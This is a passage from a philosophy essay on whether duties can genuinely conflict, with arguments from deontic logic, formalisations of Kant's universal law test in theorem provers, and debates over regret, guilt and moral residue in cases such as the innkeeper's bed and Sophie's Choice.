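| 6 | O¬A | From 2 and 5 |
| 7 | ¬O¬A | From 1, by deontic consistency |

Lines 6 and 7 contradict each other in the ordinary sense. The roof matters because □ covers physical as well as logical necessity. It is logically possible for two travellers to each have a bed, but the state of the inn makes it physically impossible.

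Deontic consistency follows from two simpler principles, so, as McConnell points out, anyone who rejects it must also reject one of them. The first is that whatever is obligatory is permissible, and the second is that an act is permissible exactly when there is no duty not to do it. Kant needed the first principle at 6:224, where he assumed that whatever is morally necessary is also morally possible. The argument also needs a step from a duty to do one thing to a duty not to do whatever excludes it, which is a case of inheritance. Given these principles, Kant's denial that duties collide follows validly from general claims that most people accept, and not only from his definition of "duty".

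Inheritance is the more doubtful of the two principles in the argument. Its best-known difficulty is the Good Samaritan paradox. The Samaritan ought to help the man whom robbers have beaten. That he helps such a man entails that robbers have beaten a man, so by inheritance it ought to be the case that robbers have beaten a man. Many logicians think a more careful statement of the principle avoids this result, and the encyclopedia still treats inheritance as basic.

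### The argument from "ought implies can"

McConnell's other argument uses agglomeration, the principle that if someone ought to do A and ought to do B, they ought to do both. It also uses the principle that ought implies can. The symbol ◇ means "possibly", so ¬◇(A & B) means that the agent cannot do both.

| Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | OA | The promise to the first traveller |
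| 2 | OB | The promise to the second traveller |
| 3 | ¬◇(A & B) | The fallen roof |
| 4 | O(A & B) | From 1 and 2, by agglomeration |
| 5 | ◇(A & B) | From 4, because ought implies can |

Here lines 3 and 5 contradict each other.

In his encyclopedia entry on moral dilemmas, Shyam Nair defends the principle that ought implies can. If we told a friend that she ought to draw a square circle, she would rightly complain that this was bad advice, and the principle explains why. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong has argued that the principle would let people escape their obligations too easily. An innkeeper who didn't want to honour his promise of a bed to a traveller could smash the bed, and he would then have no duty to provide it. A defender can answer that the innkeeper had a duty not to smash the bed, and that he now owes the traveller something else.

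McConnell offers two reasons for accepting agglomeration. It sounds right, and necessity obeys a parallel law. If it is necessary that two and two make four and necessary that three and three make six, then it is necessary that both are true. Philosophers often treat duty as a kind of moral necessity, so one might expect it to behave similarly. But many expressions don't agglomerate. *Agglomeration of ‘Ought’*, a post on an online forum, gives the example of Alice, who can afford a Prius and can afford a Camry but may not be able to afford both. The innkeeper's case makes "ought" look a little more like "can afford" than like "necessarily", but it is evidence only if one already accepts that he has both duties.

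Philosophers have written far more about the argument from agglomeration than about the one from inheritance, perhaps because Williams discussed it in an influential 1965 paper. The Stanford encyclopedia calls this odd, because deontic consistency and inheritance have a better claim to be true by definition than agglomeration and ought implies can. Brink (1994), in *Moral conflict and its structure*, also regards the argument from agglomeration as less secure. He thinks some conflicts are insoluble, but that a person in one has only a single, disjunctive obligation to do one thing or the other. On this view, the innkeeper ought to give the bed to one traveller or the other, but neither OA nor OB is true all things considered, so both arguments fail at the first line.

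### The price of keeping dilemmas

Anyone who thinks that OA and OB are both true has to reject at least one principle in each argument. The British logician E. J. Lemmon, whose 1962 paper began much of the modern debate, took dilemmas to show that "ought" does not imply "can". On this view, the innkeeper ought to give the bed to both travellers even though he can't.

Lemmon's route avoids the formal contradiction in the second table, but Nair shows that it still leaves the innkeeper with duties that nobody would accept if we keep agglomeration and inheritance. By agglomeration, he ought to do both A and B. There are no situations in which he does both, so any claim is trivially true in all of them. By inheritance, he therefore ought to do everything, including burning down the inn and not burning it down. Logicians call this an explosion of obligations.

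To stop the explosion, Lemmon has to give up either agglomeration or inheritance. Giving up inheritance would also block the first argument, and he had reason to want that, since he thought a deontic logic without deontic consistency would contain nothing but truisms and paradoxes. But we use inheritance constantly. In Nair's example, the law is that all citizens ought to vote, and everyone would infer that some citizens ought to vote. The logician Lou Goble therefore proposes modifying inheritance instead of abandoning it.

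Williams gave up agglomeration. He observed that people in a conflict think that they ought to do *each* of two things, but not that they ought to do *both*. Similarly, the innkeeper can do each of the two things but not both. Williams's observation describes well how people think in such situations, and giving up agglomeration removes line 4 of the second argument but keeps the principle that ought implies can.

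Rejecting agglomeration does not answer the first argument, which does not rely on it. Williams wanted to show that conflicts need not have the form "ought and ought not". His example was Agamemnon, who must sacrifice his daughter before a goddess will let his fleet sail to Troy. Agamemnon seems to have both a duty to kill his daughter and a duty not to. Williams restated this as a duty to further the expedition and a duty not to kill her, which he cannot fulfil together. But if Agamemnon can further the expedition only by killing her, inheritance implies that he also has a duty to kill her, which restores the original conflict. So Williams also has to reject either inheritance or deontic consistency, and that is a larger concession than giving up agglomeration.

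Rejecting agglomeration also blocks some inferences that seem valid. *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought* (Beirlaen, 2011) illustrates this with an example from the American philosopher John Horty. The law of Smith's country requires him to fight in the army or perform alternative service. Smith is a pacifist and ought not to fight. Everybody would conclude that he ought to perform alternative service. To derive this, we first combine the two duties into a single duty both to fight or serve, and not to fight. Smith can only fulfill it by serving, so by inheritance he ought to serve. Without agglomeration we can't combine the duties, and no other rule of standard deontic logic lets us derive the conclusion.

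Beirlaen's remedy is to let duties agglomerate, or combine into a single duty to do both, only when a person can fulfil both. Smith's two duties combine because he can obey the law without fighting, but the innkeeper's don't, because he can't give one bed to two people. These results seem right, but the remedy still runs into problems with duties that people inherit.

Suppose the innkeeper ought to give the bed to the first traveller. By inheritance, he ought to give it to the first traveller or sing, since doing the first means doing one or the other. He also ought to give it to the second traveller. He can fulfil both this duty and the either-or duty by giving the bed to the second traveller and singing, so Beirlaen's rule combines them. He can fulfil the combined duty only if he sings. Goble had raised difficulties of this sort for restricted agglomeration, and Beirlaen hopes to escape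 them. In his version, inheritance follows only the laws of logic, which don't rule out giving the bed to both travellers, so we can't derive a separate duty to sing. But the innkeeper still has the combined duty, and nobody would think that his two promises had committed him to singing.

### A logic that tolerates conflict

In 1973, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a logic that also abandons general agglomeration but keeps enough of it for cases like Smith's. Roughly, a person ought to do A if some way of doing A would fulfil a set of the commands that apply to them, and nobody could fulfil that whole set without doing A. Horty later recast the idea in default logic, which deals with rules that allow exceptions, such as "Birds fly."

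In default logic, one starts with the known facts and adds as many of the rules as one can without contradiction. The resulting statements, together with everything that follows from them, are called an extension. If the rules conflict, there is more than one extension, and which one results depends on which rule one adds first. The innkeeper has two extensions, one in which he gives the bed to the first traveller and one in which he gives it to the second.

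Horty describes two ways to determine a person's duties, according to a review of his later book *Reasons as Defaults* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. The credulous way counts something as a duty if at least one extension supports it, so the innkeeper ought to give the bed to the first traveller and ought to give it to the second. He has no duty to burn down the inn, and no duty to give the bed to both travellers, because no extension contains both acts. The sceptical way counts something as a duty only if every extension supports it, so the innkeeper has a single duty, to give the bed to one traveller or the other. This is Brink's answer.

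On either reading, default logic gives the right result for Smith. The law and his pacifism are consistent, so there is just one extension, and in it he performs alternative service. Default logic also avoids the conclusion that the innkeeper has a duty to sing. "He gives the bed to the first traveller or sings" belongs to one extension and "He gives the bed to the second traveller" belongs to the other, so they never combine. Default logic does better than Beirlaen's rule because it combines the commands a person starts with, not the weaker statements that follow from them.

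Credulous default logic gives up deontic consistency. In the extension where the second traveller gets the bed, the first doesn't, so the innkeeper has both a duty to give the first traveller the bed and a duty not to. If "permissible" still means that there is no duty to refrain, then giving the first traveller the bed is both obligatory and impermissible. Lemmon would have disliked this, but his warning was too strong, because the logic still lets us work out what Smith ought to do.

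The logic's conclusions also depend on how one lists the commands. If the innkeeper had made a single promise to house both travellers, there would be only one rule. The facts would block it, and the logic would imply that he owes neither traveller a bed. This seems wrong, since someone who can't keep a whole promise usually ought to keep the part he can.

Other logics also avoid both the contradiction and the explosion. The first was Brian Chellas's, from 1974. So someone can believe in genuine dilemmas without being logically inconsistent. That doesn't show that there are any, and logic alone can't decide the matter. The Stanford encyclopedia warns that if believers reject a principle only because it rules out dilemmas, and opponents reject dilemmas only because they conflict with the principle, the debate has reached a standoff. The case of Smith and the example of the square circle are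 useful because they give us reasons, independent of any view about dilemmas, to accept or reject the principles.

### Kant's test in a theorem prover

A few researchers have tried to write Kant's universal law test in a formal logic, mostly because they hope that machines could use it. They have to say exactly what a maxim is, when it fails the test, and what follows if it does. A computer can then check whether the resulting theory allows duties to conflict.

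In *Automated Kantian Ethics*, Singh (2022) used Isabelle, a program that proves theorems and checks proofs. She began with an existing deontic logic in which obligations depend on circumstances, and added the universal law test as an axiom. In her version, a maxim consists of circumstances, an act and a goal. She follows Korsgaard's practical reading, so a maxim fails the test if it would stop being effective if everyone willed it. The axiom prohibits every maxim that fails, with one restriction described below.

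Singh then checked her theory against eight properties that she thinks any version of Kant's ethics should have, including that obligations never contradict each other. Her theory has all eight, and the logic without the axiom has none. She also implemented the philosopher Moshe Kroy's 1976 formalisation, which has two of the eight and fails the check on contradictory obligations.

According to Singh, Kroy's main principle is that if an act is permissible for someone, it is permissible for everyone. This prevents people from making exceptions for themselves, which Kant cared about, but it doesn't rule out contradictory duties. Suppose every innkeeper had a duty to give a certain bed to a certain guest and also a duty not to. Neither giving the bed nor withholding it would be permissible for any of them, so no innkeeper would have a permission that others lacked, and Kroy's principle would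 be satisfied.

Singh's proof that duties don't contradict each other starts from what she calls the distributive property. This says that "you ought to do A and you ought to do B" is equivalent to "you ought to do both A and B", so it includes agglomeration. The proof then takes three steps:

1. Suppose someone has a duty to do A and a duty not to do A.
2. By the distributive property, he has a duty both to do A and not to do it.
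3. In the underlying logic, nobody can have a duty to do something impossible. So he has no such duty, and the supposition is false.

This is McConnell's argument from agglomeration, with "not doing A" in place of B. It holds for any logic with these two principles, whatever else it contains about maxims. Someone who agrees with Williams about agglomeration will therefore reject the proof's second step. Singh defends the distributive property by arguing that the two English sentences seem to mean the same thing, but Williams denied that they do.

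### Badly formed maxims

While building the theory, Singh discovered that it becomes inconsistent if the universal law test applies to every maxim. The inconsistency comes from maxims whose circumstances already include the act and the goal, such as "When I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast to eat breakfast." She calls these maxims badly formed and exempts them from the test. She found no discussion of this problem in the literature on Kant.

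The inconsistency seems to arise from her definitions. A maxim is effective only if its goal comes about when the person wills the maxim and not otherwise. But everybody follows the breakfast maxim automatically, whether or not they are having breakfast, because it requires only what they are already doing. The maxim is therefore ineffective even when everyone wills it, so the test prohibits it. Yet a person who is eating breakfast cannot at the same time not eat it, and the underlying logic allows no duty to do the impossible.

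Singh thinks the exemption is philosophically interesting as well as convenient, because "I will do X when X for reason X" can't guide anybody's action and so is the wrong kind of principle to test. This seems right, and it agrees with Korsgaard's view that a proper maxim has to include a recognisable reason for acting. A Kantian would therefore have grounds for the exemption even if no computer had found a problem, so it isn't a trick for saving the theory.

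However, Singh's formula for a well-formed maxim is stricter than her explanation of it. Her explanation requires only that the circumstances not already contain the act and the goal. The formula puts the "not" after "in every possible world" instead of before it, so it requires that in every possible world the circumstances hold and the person doesn't do the act. Taken literally, the maxim of returning a borrowed sword would be well formed only if the borrower returned it in no possible world, and the maxim of not returning it only if he returned it in all of them. The test could then never apply to both maxims at once. Moving the "not" would fix this, but someone would have to rerun the checks to see whether all eight properties still hold.

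### When the facts don't fit the theory

Singh also showed that her theory is consistent. A companion program to Isabelle found a model, a small imaginary universe with one possible world and two people, in which all the axioms are true. One model is enough to prove consistency, just as one possible world is enough under Marcus's definition. But neither the model nor the definition settles what happens when duties conflict.

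Suppose a choir has three rules: everyone under twenty stands on the left, every bass stands on the right, and nobody stands on both sides. These rules are consistent, since a choir with no basses under twenty can follow them all. But if a nineteen-year-old bass joins, the rules and the facts about him together imply both that he stands on both sides and that he doesn't.

A theory like Singh's would have the same problem if there were no universalisable maxim on either side of a decision. By Kleingeld's rule about acts, the agent would then have a duty to do something and a duty not to do it. If the theory also contains a theorem that duties never contradict each other, the test and the facts can't all be true. In ordinary logic everything follows from a contradiction, so a computer reasoning from the test and the facts could prove that any act is obligatory, or that none is.

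The theorem therefore shows only that if a double failure happened, adding a true description of it to the theory would make the theory inconsistent. It doesn't show that double failures never happen. A Kantian who is confident that the test never fails on both sides will see no danger in this. Anyone else will want an argument about the test itself, because proving from agglomeration that duties can't conflict doesn't change the test's results.

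One could also remove the theorem. A credulous default logic would represent both duties and still allow sensible conclusions about everything else. This would be safer for a machine that has to keep working, though the machine would still have to choose between the two acts.

### Two obligations with one useless purpose

Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, takes another approach, using a logic in which moral verdicts apply to an act together with a purpose. For example, cutting someone with a knife may be permissible if the purpose is to save her life in surgery and impermissible if the purpose is to get her job. Olson leaves circumstances out of maxims because he worries that people would tailor their maxims to get the verdict they wanted.

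In Olson's version of the test, an agent wills a maxim and also wills that everyone with the same purpose act on it. If a contradiction follows, the maxim is impermissible. A maxim that the logic cannot prove permissible also counts as impermissible. An act is obligatory for a purpose if omitting it for that purpose is impermissible.

The last definition produces Olson's duty to help others. An agent, Karli, considers never helping anyone, in order to have time for leisure. All rational agents need help from someone to stay alive, and must be alive to will anything. If Karli willed that everyone who wanted leisure refuse to help, she would be willing a world in which she is dead. But by willing anything, she also wills that she is alive. So it is impermissible for her never to help others for the sake of leisure. By definition, it is then obligatory for her to help somebody for the sake of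 leisure. This is a strange way to put the duty, since leisure is not the reason to help people.

Olson doesn't discuss what happens when neither the act nor its omission would achieve the purpose, but we can derive the answer from his definitions. Suppose the borrower wants to cure his friend's madness, but neither returning the sword nor keeping it would do so.

1. Suppose that the borrower wills the maxim of returning the sword to cure his friend. One of Olson's rules is that whoever acts on a maxim takes the act to be a cause of the purpose. The borrower therefore wills that returning the sword cures his friend.
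2. It is a fact that returning the sword doesn't cure him. Another rule is that whoever wills something also wills whatever it entails, and Olson's proofs use this rule to carry background facts into the agent's will. The borrower therefore also wills that returning the sword doesn't cure his friend.
3. Nobody can consistently will both, so returning the sword to cure the friend is impermissible.
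4. The same reasoning applies to not returning it, so not returning the sword to cure the friend is impermissible too.
5. Since omitting the return for this purpose is impermissible, returning the sword is obligatory for it. Since returning it is impermissible, not returning it is obligatory as well.

The borrower ought to return the sword to cure his friend, and he ought not to return it to cure his friend. Both maxims fail because they are useless, before universalisation plays any part. Olson can't stop background facts from entering the will, because his proof that false promises are wrong uses the same step to bring in the fact that people stop believing promises when others break them.

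The logic yields both obligations without becoming inconsistent, because Olson's definitions don't include the principle that whatever is obligatory is permissible. Each obligation holds only for the purpose of curing the friend, so the borrower can avoid both by keeping the sword for a different purpose, such as protecting his neighbours. Kant said that we can always escape a hypothetical imperative by giving up the aim, so a conflict of this kind is not yet a conflict between categorical imperatives.

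An amendment could still remove the conflict, for example by calling an act obligatory for a purpose only if omitting it is impermissible and doing it is permissible. Neither returning the sword nor keeping it is permissible as a cure, so neither would be obligatory. But Olson's account would then probably lose the duty to help others, because Karli would have to help somebody *for the sake of leisure*, and that maxim is also impermissible if helping people doesn't give her leisure.

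The better option is to test only maxims whose act would actually bring about the purpose. The borrower's two useless maxims would then receive no verdict. Olson would also have to exempt them from his rule that whatever can't be proved permissible is impermissible, or the double obligation would return. Karli's refusal to help does give her more leisure, so her maxim would still be tested and would fail.

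## Can both duties bind when only one can be met?

One can consistently believe that the innkeeper owes his last bed to each of two travellers if one gives up a principle or two about "ought". But the consistency of a belief is not a reason to hold it. Bernard Williams offered a reason, based on what people feel after making such a choice, in *Ethical consistency*, a 1965 paper that he later reprinted in *Problems of the Self*.

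### The "ought" that survives

Williams begins with conflicts outside morality. A man believes that a certain politician became a minister in October 1964 and that this politician is a Conservative. Then he learns that no minister who took office that month was a Conservative. The discovery weakens at least one of his beliefs, because they can't both be true, and once he decides which is false he no longer holds it. Desires are different. An Australian may want to spend Christmas in Austria and also want to spend it in the heat at home. Learning that he can't do both doesn't make him want either any less, and if he flies to Austria, the other desire may return as regret.

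People sometimes regret losing a belief too. Williams mentions a father who finally has to stop believing that his son survived a shipwreck. But the father is unhappy because he wanted the belief to be true, not just because he had held it. Having had a desire, however, is enough to explain why someone regrets giving it up.

Williams thinks that conflicting duties are more like the Australian's wishes than like the beliefs about the minister. When the innkeeper realises that he can't house both travellers, neither promise starts to look doubtful, and both may seem more pressing the longer he thinks about them. He is trying to act for the best, which Williams calls "a frame of mind that acknowledges the presence of both", rather than to find the true duty and reject a false one. Once he has given the bed to one traveller, he may regret failing the other and try to make it up to her. Williams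 concludes that deciding what to do need not eliminate either "ought".

If this is right, Kant's account at 6:224 describes the innkeeper badly. If he only ever had one duty, he should feel something like relief at narrowly avoiding an error, or some satisfaction at getting the answer right.

Williams has a similar complaint about the British philosopher R. M. Hare, who thought that a person in a conflict has to revise one of the principles that led to it. Someone who has revised one can face the same situation again without qualms, because his principles no longer conflict. Williams allows that people sometimes discover a principle was too simple. But they may also learn that they ought to stay out of such situations because both duties apply there. For example, an innkeeper who resolves never again to promise every bed under a bad roof hasn't added an exception to his rule about promises.

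The innkeeper also can't escape the conflict by becoming indifferent to promises while still admitting that his guests have claims on him, because he may not ignore a moral claim. People who are tired of frustrated desires, by contrast, can try to want fewer things, which may be sad but isn't inconsistent.

### Does regret show that a duty was broken?

Williams denies that it is irrational for a person who has acted for the best to regret what he did. Decent people do have such regrets, he argues, and we don't think less of them for it. We might even be reassured that someone who broke a promise for a good reason still minds having broken it. His extreme case is Agamemnon, who kills his daughter so that his fleet can sail. Williams thinks only a glib moralist would call Agamemnon irrational for lying awake afterwards, even if he accepts every argument for the expedition.

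Another objection is that the distress is merely natural, since people hate causing pain whatever they think about their duties. Williams doubts that the distress and the belief can be separated so neatly, because a person's distress at causing needless suffering partly expresses the belief that he ought not to cause it. An example from Edmund Santurri, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggests that the distress can sometimes occur without the belief. An army medic who has to amputate a soldier's leg on the battlefield without enough anaesthetic will intensely regret the pain, but she has no reason to think that she ought not to have operated.

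Promises are a better case for Williams. Someone may break a promise without causing anybody pain and still regret it, which he could hardly do unless he thought promises mattered morally. It is less clear that he must also think he has broken a duty. Fives (2024) objects that Williams needs a further step to explain why anyone should regret not acting on a defeated reason. Timmermann's Kantian account explains the regret without a second duty, because the defeated ground is still real and the person can regret neglecting it.

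In *Conflict, Regret, and Modern Moral Philosophy*, Leonard Kahn (2011) takes up the charge by Williams, and more recently Jonathan Dancy, that theories like Kant's cannot make sense of regret. He first distinguishes outweighing a consideration from cancelling it. If a traveller tells the innkeeper that she no longer wants the bed, she cancels his promise and leaves him nothing to regret. If he gives her bed to a man who would otherwise freeze, the man's need outweighs the promise, but the promise still counts for something. The charge is fair against a Kantian who thinks that every ground of obligation that doesn't prevail is cancelled, but 6:224 doesn't require that view.

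Williams's argument also doesn't quite establish that genuine dilemmas exist. He claims regret is appropriate even when a person is convinced he acted for the best, and in many such cases one duty did override the other. The borrower who keeps his mad friend's sword may regret breaking his word, although hardly anyone thinks his case is a dilemma.

### From regret to guilt

Later defenders of dilemmas have relied on guilt as well as regret. They often use Jean-Paul Sartre's case of a student whose brother had died in the German offensive of 1940. The student wanted to avenge his brother and fight the Germans, but his mother lived with him and he was her one consolation. If he joins the Free French, he will probably feel guilty about abandoning his mother, and the guilt seems appropriate. If he stays at home, guilt about not fighting would be just as appropriate. If guilt is appropriate only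 when someone has done wrong, then the student does wrong whichever he chooses.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two objections to this argument. The first is that it begs the question. Everyone agrees that the student should feel bad, but he might feel regret rather than guilt. The two can be equally painful, but only guilt includes the belief that one has done something wrong. To know that guilt is appropriate, we would already have to know that the student did wrong, which is what the argument was supposed to prove.

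This seems right about the student, since we can easily describe him as full of regret without leaving anything out. The second objection is that guilt can make sense even when nobody has done wrong. A careful driver named Bill, who is under the speed limit and has the right of way, kills a seven-year-old boy whose sled skids under his car. Bill couldn't have seen the boy coming, yet he feels guilty. He could truthfully say that it wasn't his fault and that he owes the parents no apology, but most of us would be disturbed if he felt that way.

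Some moral psychologists think that emotions like guilt are quick, automatic reactions to breaking a norm, and that slower reasoning takes over when norms conflict. If so, people will tend to feel guilty about doing something that is normally wrong, even when it is justified. The student's guilt would then be poor evidence that he had done wrong, even if a lack of guilt would worry us.

### Apologies and repairs

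Moral residue includes actions as well as feelings. The innkeeper ought to apologise to the traveller he turns away and help her find another room. Someone who believes in moral dilemmas can argue that nobody has to make amends for doing the right thing, so the innkeeper must have wronged her.

But people often owe something after acting rightly. W. D. Ross thought that someone who breaks a trivial promise to help a person in need should make it up to the person he promised, although he did nothing wrong. Simon Blackburn describes a coach who rightly picks Agnes for the team instead of Belinda. A good coach will talk to Belinda afterwards, encourage her and give her some tips, even though no duties conflicted.

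Blackburn's example explains less than Ross's, because Belinda had no right to a place on the team, whereas the traveller had been promised a bed. A stranger who arrives without a reservation may hope for the innkeeper's sympathy, but she can't complain that he let her down. So the innkeeper's promise, and not just ordinary decency, must help to explain what he owes the traveller afterwards. But this doesn't show that he had a duty, all things considered, to give her the bed. A promise may give him a duty to keep it or, if something more important prevents that, a duty to make amends.

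Williams considers an argument that might seem to release the innkeeper from his duty to the traveller he turns away. If he gives the bed to the second traveller, he can no longer give it to the first. Since ought implies can, he then no longer has a duty to do so. The same reasoning applies to the second traveller if he gives the bed to the first.

This argument shows only that a duty to do something ends when doing it becomes impossible. Someone who stays in a pub until his train has gone can no longer catch it, but he still ought to have caught it. The argument does not settle whether the innkeeper had two duties when he made his choice, or what he owes the traveller now.

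### Sophie's two children

In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, a guard at a Nazi concentration camp tells Sophie that she must choose which of her two children will live and which will die. If she refuses, the guards will kill both.

Sophie has a reason to save each child because each is her child. Philosophers call this kind of conflict symmetrical, because the same principle produces both duties. People who deny that genuine moral dilemmas exist can usually hope to show that one principle takes priority over another, but a principle cannot override itself. Putting perfect duties before imperfect ones doesn't help either, because Sophie has the same kind of duty to each child.

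The usual reply is that Sophie has a single disjunctive duty to save one child or the other. Brink gave the same answer for the innkeeper. We readily accept this reasoning in other cases, even if here it may sound like a trick to avoid an unwelcome conclusion. Suppose two strangers are drowning and a swimmer can reach either of them but not both. Few people would say she does wrong whichever one she saves. Similarly, someone who can afford a useful gift to only one charity doesn't wrong the others. Symmetry between the options therefore isn't enough to create a dilemma.

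Unlike the swimmer, Sophie is the children's mother and has to name the child who will die, and these differences might still matter. Some philosophers distinguish obligation dilemmas, in which more than one available act is obligatory, from prohibition dilemmas, in which every available act is forbidden. The student's case would be an obligation dilemma and Sophie's a prohibition dilemma. "Do one or the other" is natural advice to someone with two good things to do, but much less natural if both acts are forbidden. Peter Vallentyne has argued that plausible principles of deontic logic may rule out obligation dilemmas without ruling out prohibition dilemmas.

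### A ban on letting things happen

Whether every available act could be forbidden depends on what kinds of prohibition there are. In *The Moral Theory Behind Moral Dilemmas*, Rajczi (2002) starts with a simple theory on which people compare the reasons for each act and do whatever the stronger reasons support. If the reasons are equal, there is at most a duty to do one act or the other. This theory excludes dilemmas, as long as ought implies can. Without that principle, someone could say that Sophie has most reason to save both children and so ought to save both.

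Many people also believe in absolute prohibitions, which no amount of good can outweigh. The familiar ones, against murder, torture and mutilation, all concern what people freely do, not what they allow to happen, so anyone can obey all of them at once by doing nothing. Rajczi concludes that a dilemma requires an absolute prohibition on *allowing* something.

In his example, taken from Thomas Nagel, a bomb will destroy a city unless somebody tortures a terrorist. If torture is absolutely forbidden and letting people die is not, one must let the bomb go off. If neither is absolutely forbidden, one weighs the reasons. There is a dilemma only if both are absolutely forbidden.

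The same reasoning applies to Sophie. If she may never name a child for the guards to kill, she must refuse and lose both children. That duty would be terrible, but she faces a dilemma only if she is also absolutely forbidden to let both children die when she could have saved one.

Opponents object that such a prohibition makes no sense in the bomb case because it would depend on how many people are in danger. Absolute prohibitions apply to kinds of acts, they argue, and letting a million people die is the same kind of act as letting nine hundred thousand die. Rajczi accepts this point but replies that there could instead be a prohibition on letting *anyone* die. He finds no good reason to rule out such a prohibition, though he doesn't claim to have shown that one exists.

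A prohibition that broad would put the swimmer in a dilemma too, since she lets a stranger die whichever one she saves, and the judgment that nearly everyone shares about her would be false. A narrower rule, that parents must never let their own children die, would cover Sophie but not the swimmer. Rajczi denies that we ordinarily accept such a rule, because we think it is wrong to murder someone for food even if one's children are starving. But a believer in dilemmas can agree that the murder is wrong and add that letting the children starve is also wrong. The example counts against the rule only if one assumes that the parent has a permissible option.

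Lisa Tessman defends something like the narrower rule. She argues that some moral requirements are non-negotiable, meaning that breaking them imposes a loss that nobody should have to bear and no benefit can make up for. Saving one of Sophie's children doesn't make up for the death of the other. But this only establishes what Sophie and the dead child have lost. We need a further argument to show that Sophie, rather than the guard, did wrong by causing that loss.

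### Kantians on both sides

Some Kantians reject Kant's denial of moral dilemmas. In *Kant on Moral Dilemmas*, Hay (2022) argues that Kantians can and should accept them. The standard obstacle is the principle that ought implies can, which interpreters usually attribute to Kant. In Rodríguez-González Barredo's example, the bystander must strive to save everyone on the tracks even though she can't succeed, which shows how a Kantian might loosen that principle.

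Hay thinks Kantians *should* accept dilemmas for a political reason. Work on oppression shows that dilemmas are especially likely to affect the most vulnerable people, so a moral theory that excludes dilemmas will omit something important about these people's lives. Suppose that a woman without immigration papers sees her foreman abusing a younger worker. If she reports him, the authorities may deport her and separate her from her children. If she keeps quiet, the abuse will continue. A colleague with a passport could report the foreman and go home to his family. Unlike the innkeeper's conflict, which came from a fallen roof, hers comes from the way other people have arranged the law and her workplace.

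Examples like this make it plausible that injustice burdens some people with far more moral conflicts than others, but they don't show that the conflicts are genuine dilemmas. An opponent can say that the woman has only one duty, whichever it is, and that she will suffer unfairly for fulfilling it. It is also uncomfortable to conclude that the people with the least power are the ones who most often cannot avoid doing wrong. A defender of Hay's view could answer that depriving people of the chance to act well is part of what makes oppression so bad.

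Thomas Hill, by contrast, agrees with Kant that genuine dilemmas are impossible, and he makes no exception for people who brought the conflict on themselves. Alan Donagan, who otherwise rejected dilemmas, thought a person could get into one by his own wrongdoing, as an innkeeper might by knowingly promising one bed to two people. According to Hill, people are often guilty, but morality still requires them, in each new decision, "to act rightly from that point on". The innkeeper did wrong when he made the second promise, but it doesn't follow that he must do wrong again tonight, and he still needs to know who should get the bed.

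Hill thinks Kantian theory has gaps in tragic cases. In a dilemma, both of the student's options would be wrong under the theory, whereas in a gap neither is wrong but the theory gives him no way to choose. A gap also differs from uncertainty about the facts. If the student merely doesn't know whether he would ever reach the front, there may be a right answer that he can't see, but in a gap the theory has no answer. Hill doubts that we should always try to fill the gaps. A theory that specified which child Sophie should save would be more complete than Kant's, but not obviously better.

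Hill also explains moral residue without dilemmas. He thinks that a person who found no better option shouldn't feel guilty about the choice, but that she should feel especially bad about the people she harmed and regret her own part in the harm. This is more than the regret anyone might feel on hearing of a neighbour's fire. Hill's account fits Sophie well, and Bill too, though his case involved no choice between duties. It also answers much of Williams's complaint, because a Kantian who accepts it doesn't expect Sophie to feel relieved that she avoided a mistake.

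### Assuming that there is an answer

Cholbi (2016, *Canadian Journal of Philosophy*) rejects both the claim that moral dilemmas exist and the claim that they don't. He treats the denial of dilemmas as a regulative ideal, an assumption that guides an inquiry without being one of its findings. A detective, for example, assumes that the evidence will fit together, and so keeps looking when two witnesses disagree. Cholbi thinks that people deliberating about morality similarly make the implicit assumption that there are no genuine dilemmas.

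This is good advice for anyone who has time. The woman who witnesses the abuse may find a union official or a lawyer who can report the foreman without naming her, and she is more likely to find one if she assumes there is some way to do right by everyone. The assumption can be useful even if it is sometimes false. But it can't help Sophie, who has no time to look for another option and probably wouldn't find one.

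Cholbi argues that his view explains moral residue better than either of its rivals. It does seem to fit one kind of residue, since a person who has always assumed that there was a right answer may keep wondering whether she missed it. But Williams wrote that Agamemnon lies awake "not because of a doubt, but because of a certainty". Agamemnon knows what he has done, and proof that he had no better option wouldn't help him sleep.

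Williams also came to reject the comparison with inquiry. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Bernard Williams*, he argued in another paper that rationality requires people to regard conflicts between their beliefs as ultimately eliminable, but doesn't require this for ethical conflicts. The detective has to assume that the witnesses can't both be right, because they are describing the same events. Williams and Kant disagree about whether a person with two duties must assume something similar, so Cholbi's ideal needs support besides the analogy.

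### What "binding" means

Philosophers who disagree about whether both duties bind don't always mean the same thing by "bind". A duty might bind a person by guiding her choice, by making her blameworthy if she fails to fulfil it, or by leaving her with something to make up for.

If binding means guiding choice, defenders and opponents of moral dilemmas have little to argue about. Williams doesn't advise the innkeeper to house both travellers, and he can agree with his opponents that a traveller who is ill should have the bed, or that either may have it if nothing distinguishes them. Most people on either side would also advise Sophie to save one child rather than lose both. Someone who thinks she does wrong whichever child she names can still regard the death of both as worse. Anyone who tells her to refuse probably does so because they think naming a child is absolutely forbidden, and an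 opponent of dilemmas could think that too.

The parties also largely agree about what the innkeeper owes the second traveller afterwards. Williams would say that his "ought" to her still holds, Timmermann that the defeated ground of obligation remains a reason for regret, and Ross that he should make it up to her. They can all tell him to apologise and find her another room, so their different explanations of this duty make no practical difference to her.

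In *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas*, Sayre-McCord (2013) defines a genuine dilemma as a situation in which anything a person does is wrong and an appropriate ground for recrimination, condemnation, blame or guilt. He points out that the less we imply by calling an act wrong, the less it matters whether such situations exist. On his definition, anyone who believes in dilemmas has to say that it would be appropriate to condemn Sophie, or for her to condemn herself, whichever child she saved. That is very hard to accept, because although we understand why she feels guilty and might think less of her if she didn't, a stranger who reproached her would be cruel and mistaken.

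This also affects how far Hay and Hill disagree. If accepting dilemmas means only that the woman who keeps quiet about her foreman has failed to meet a real claim and should regret it, Hill's account of residue already allows for that. If it means that she has done wrong in Sayre-McCord's sense, Hay and Hill disagree about whether the younger worker could justly blame her.

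## How do deontologists decide between conflicting duties?

The borrower still has to decide what to do when his mad friend comes for the sword, whatever philosophers call the duty he doesn't fulfil. Deontologists can't tell him to choose the act with the best results, because they think that duties such as keeping promises don't rest on results alone. Few of them want to follow Kant in always putting perfect duties ahead of imperfect ones, since under that rule he might have to return the sword.

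### Putting duties in order

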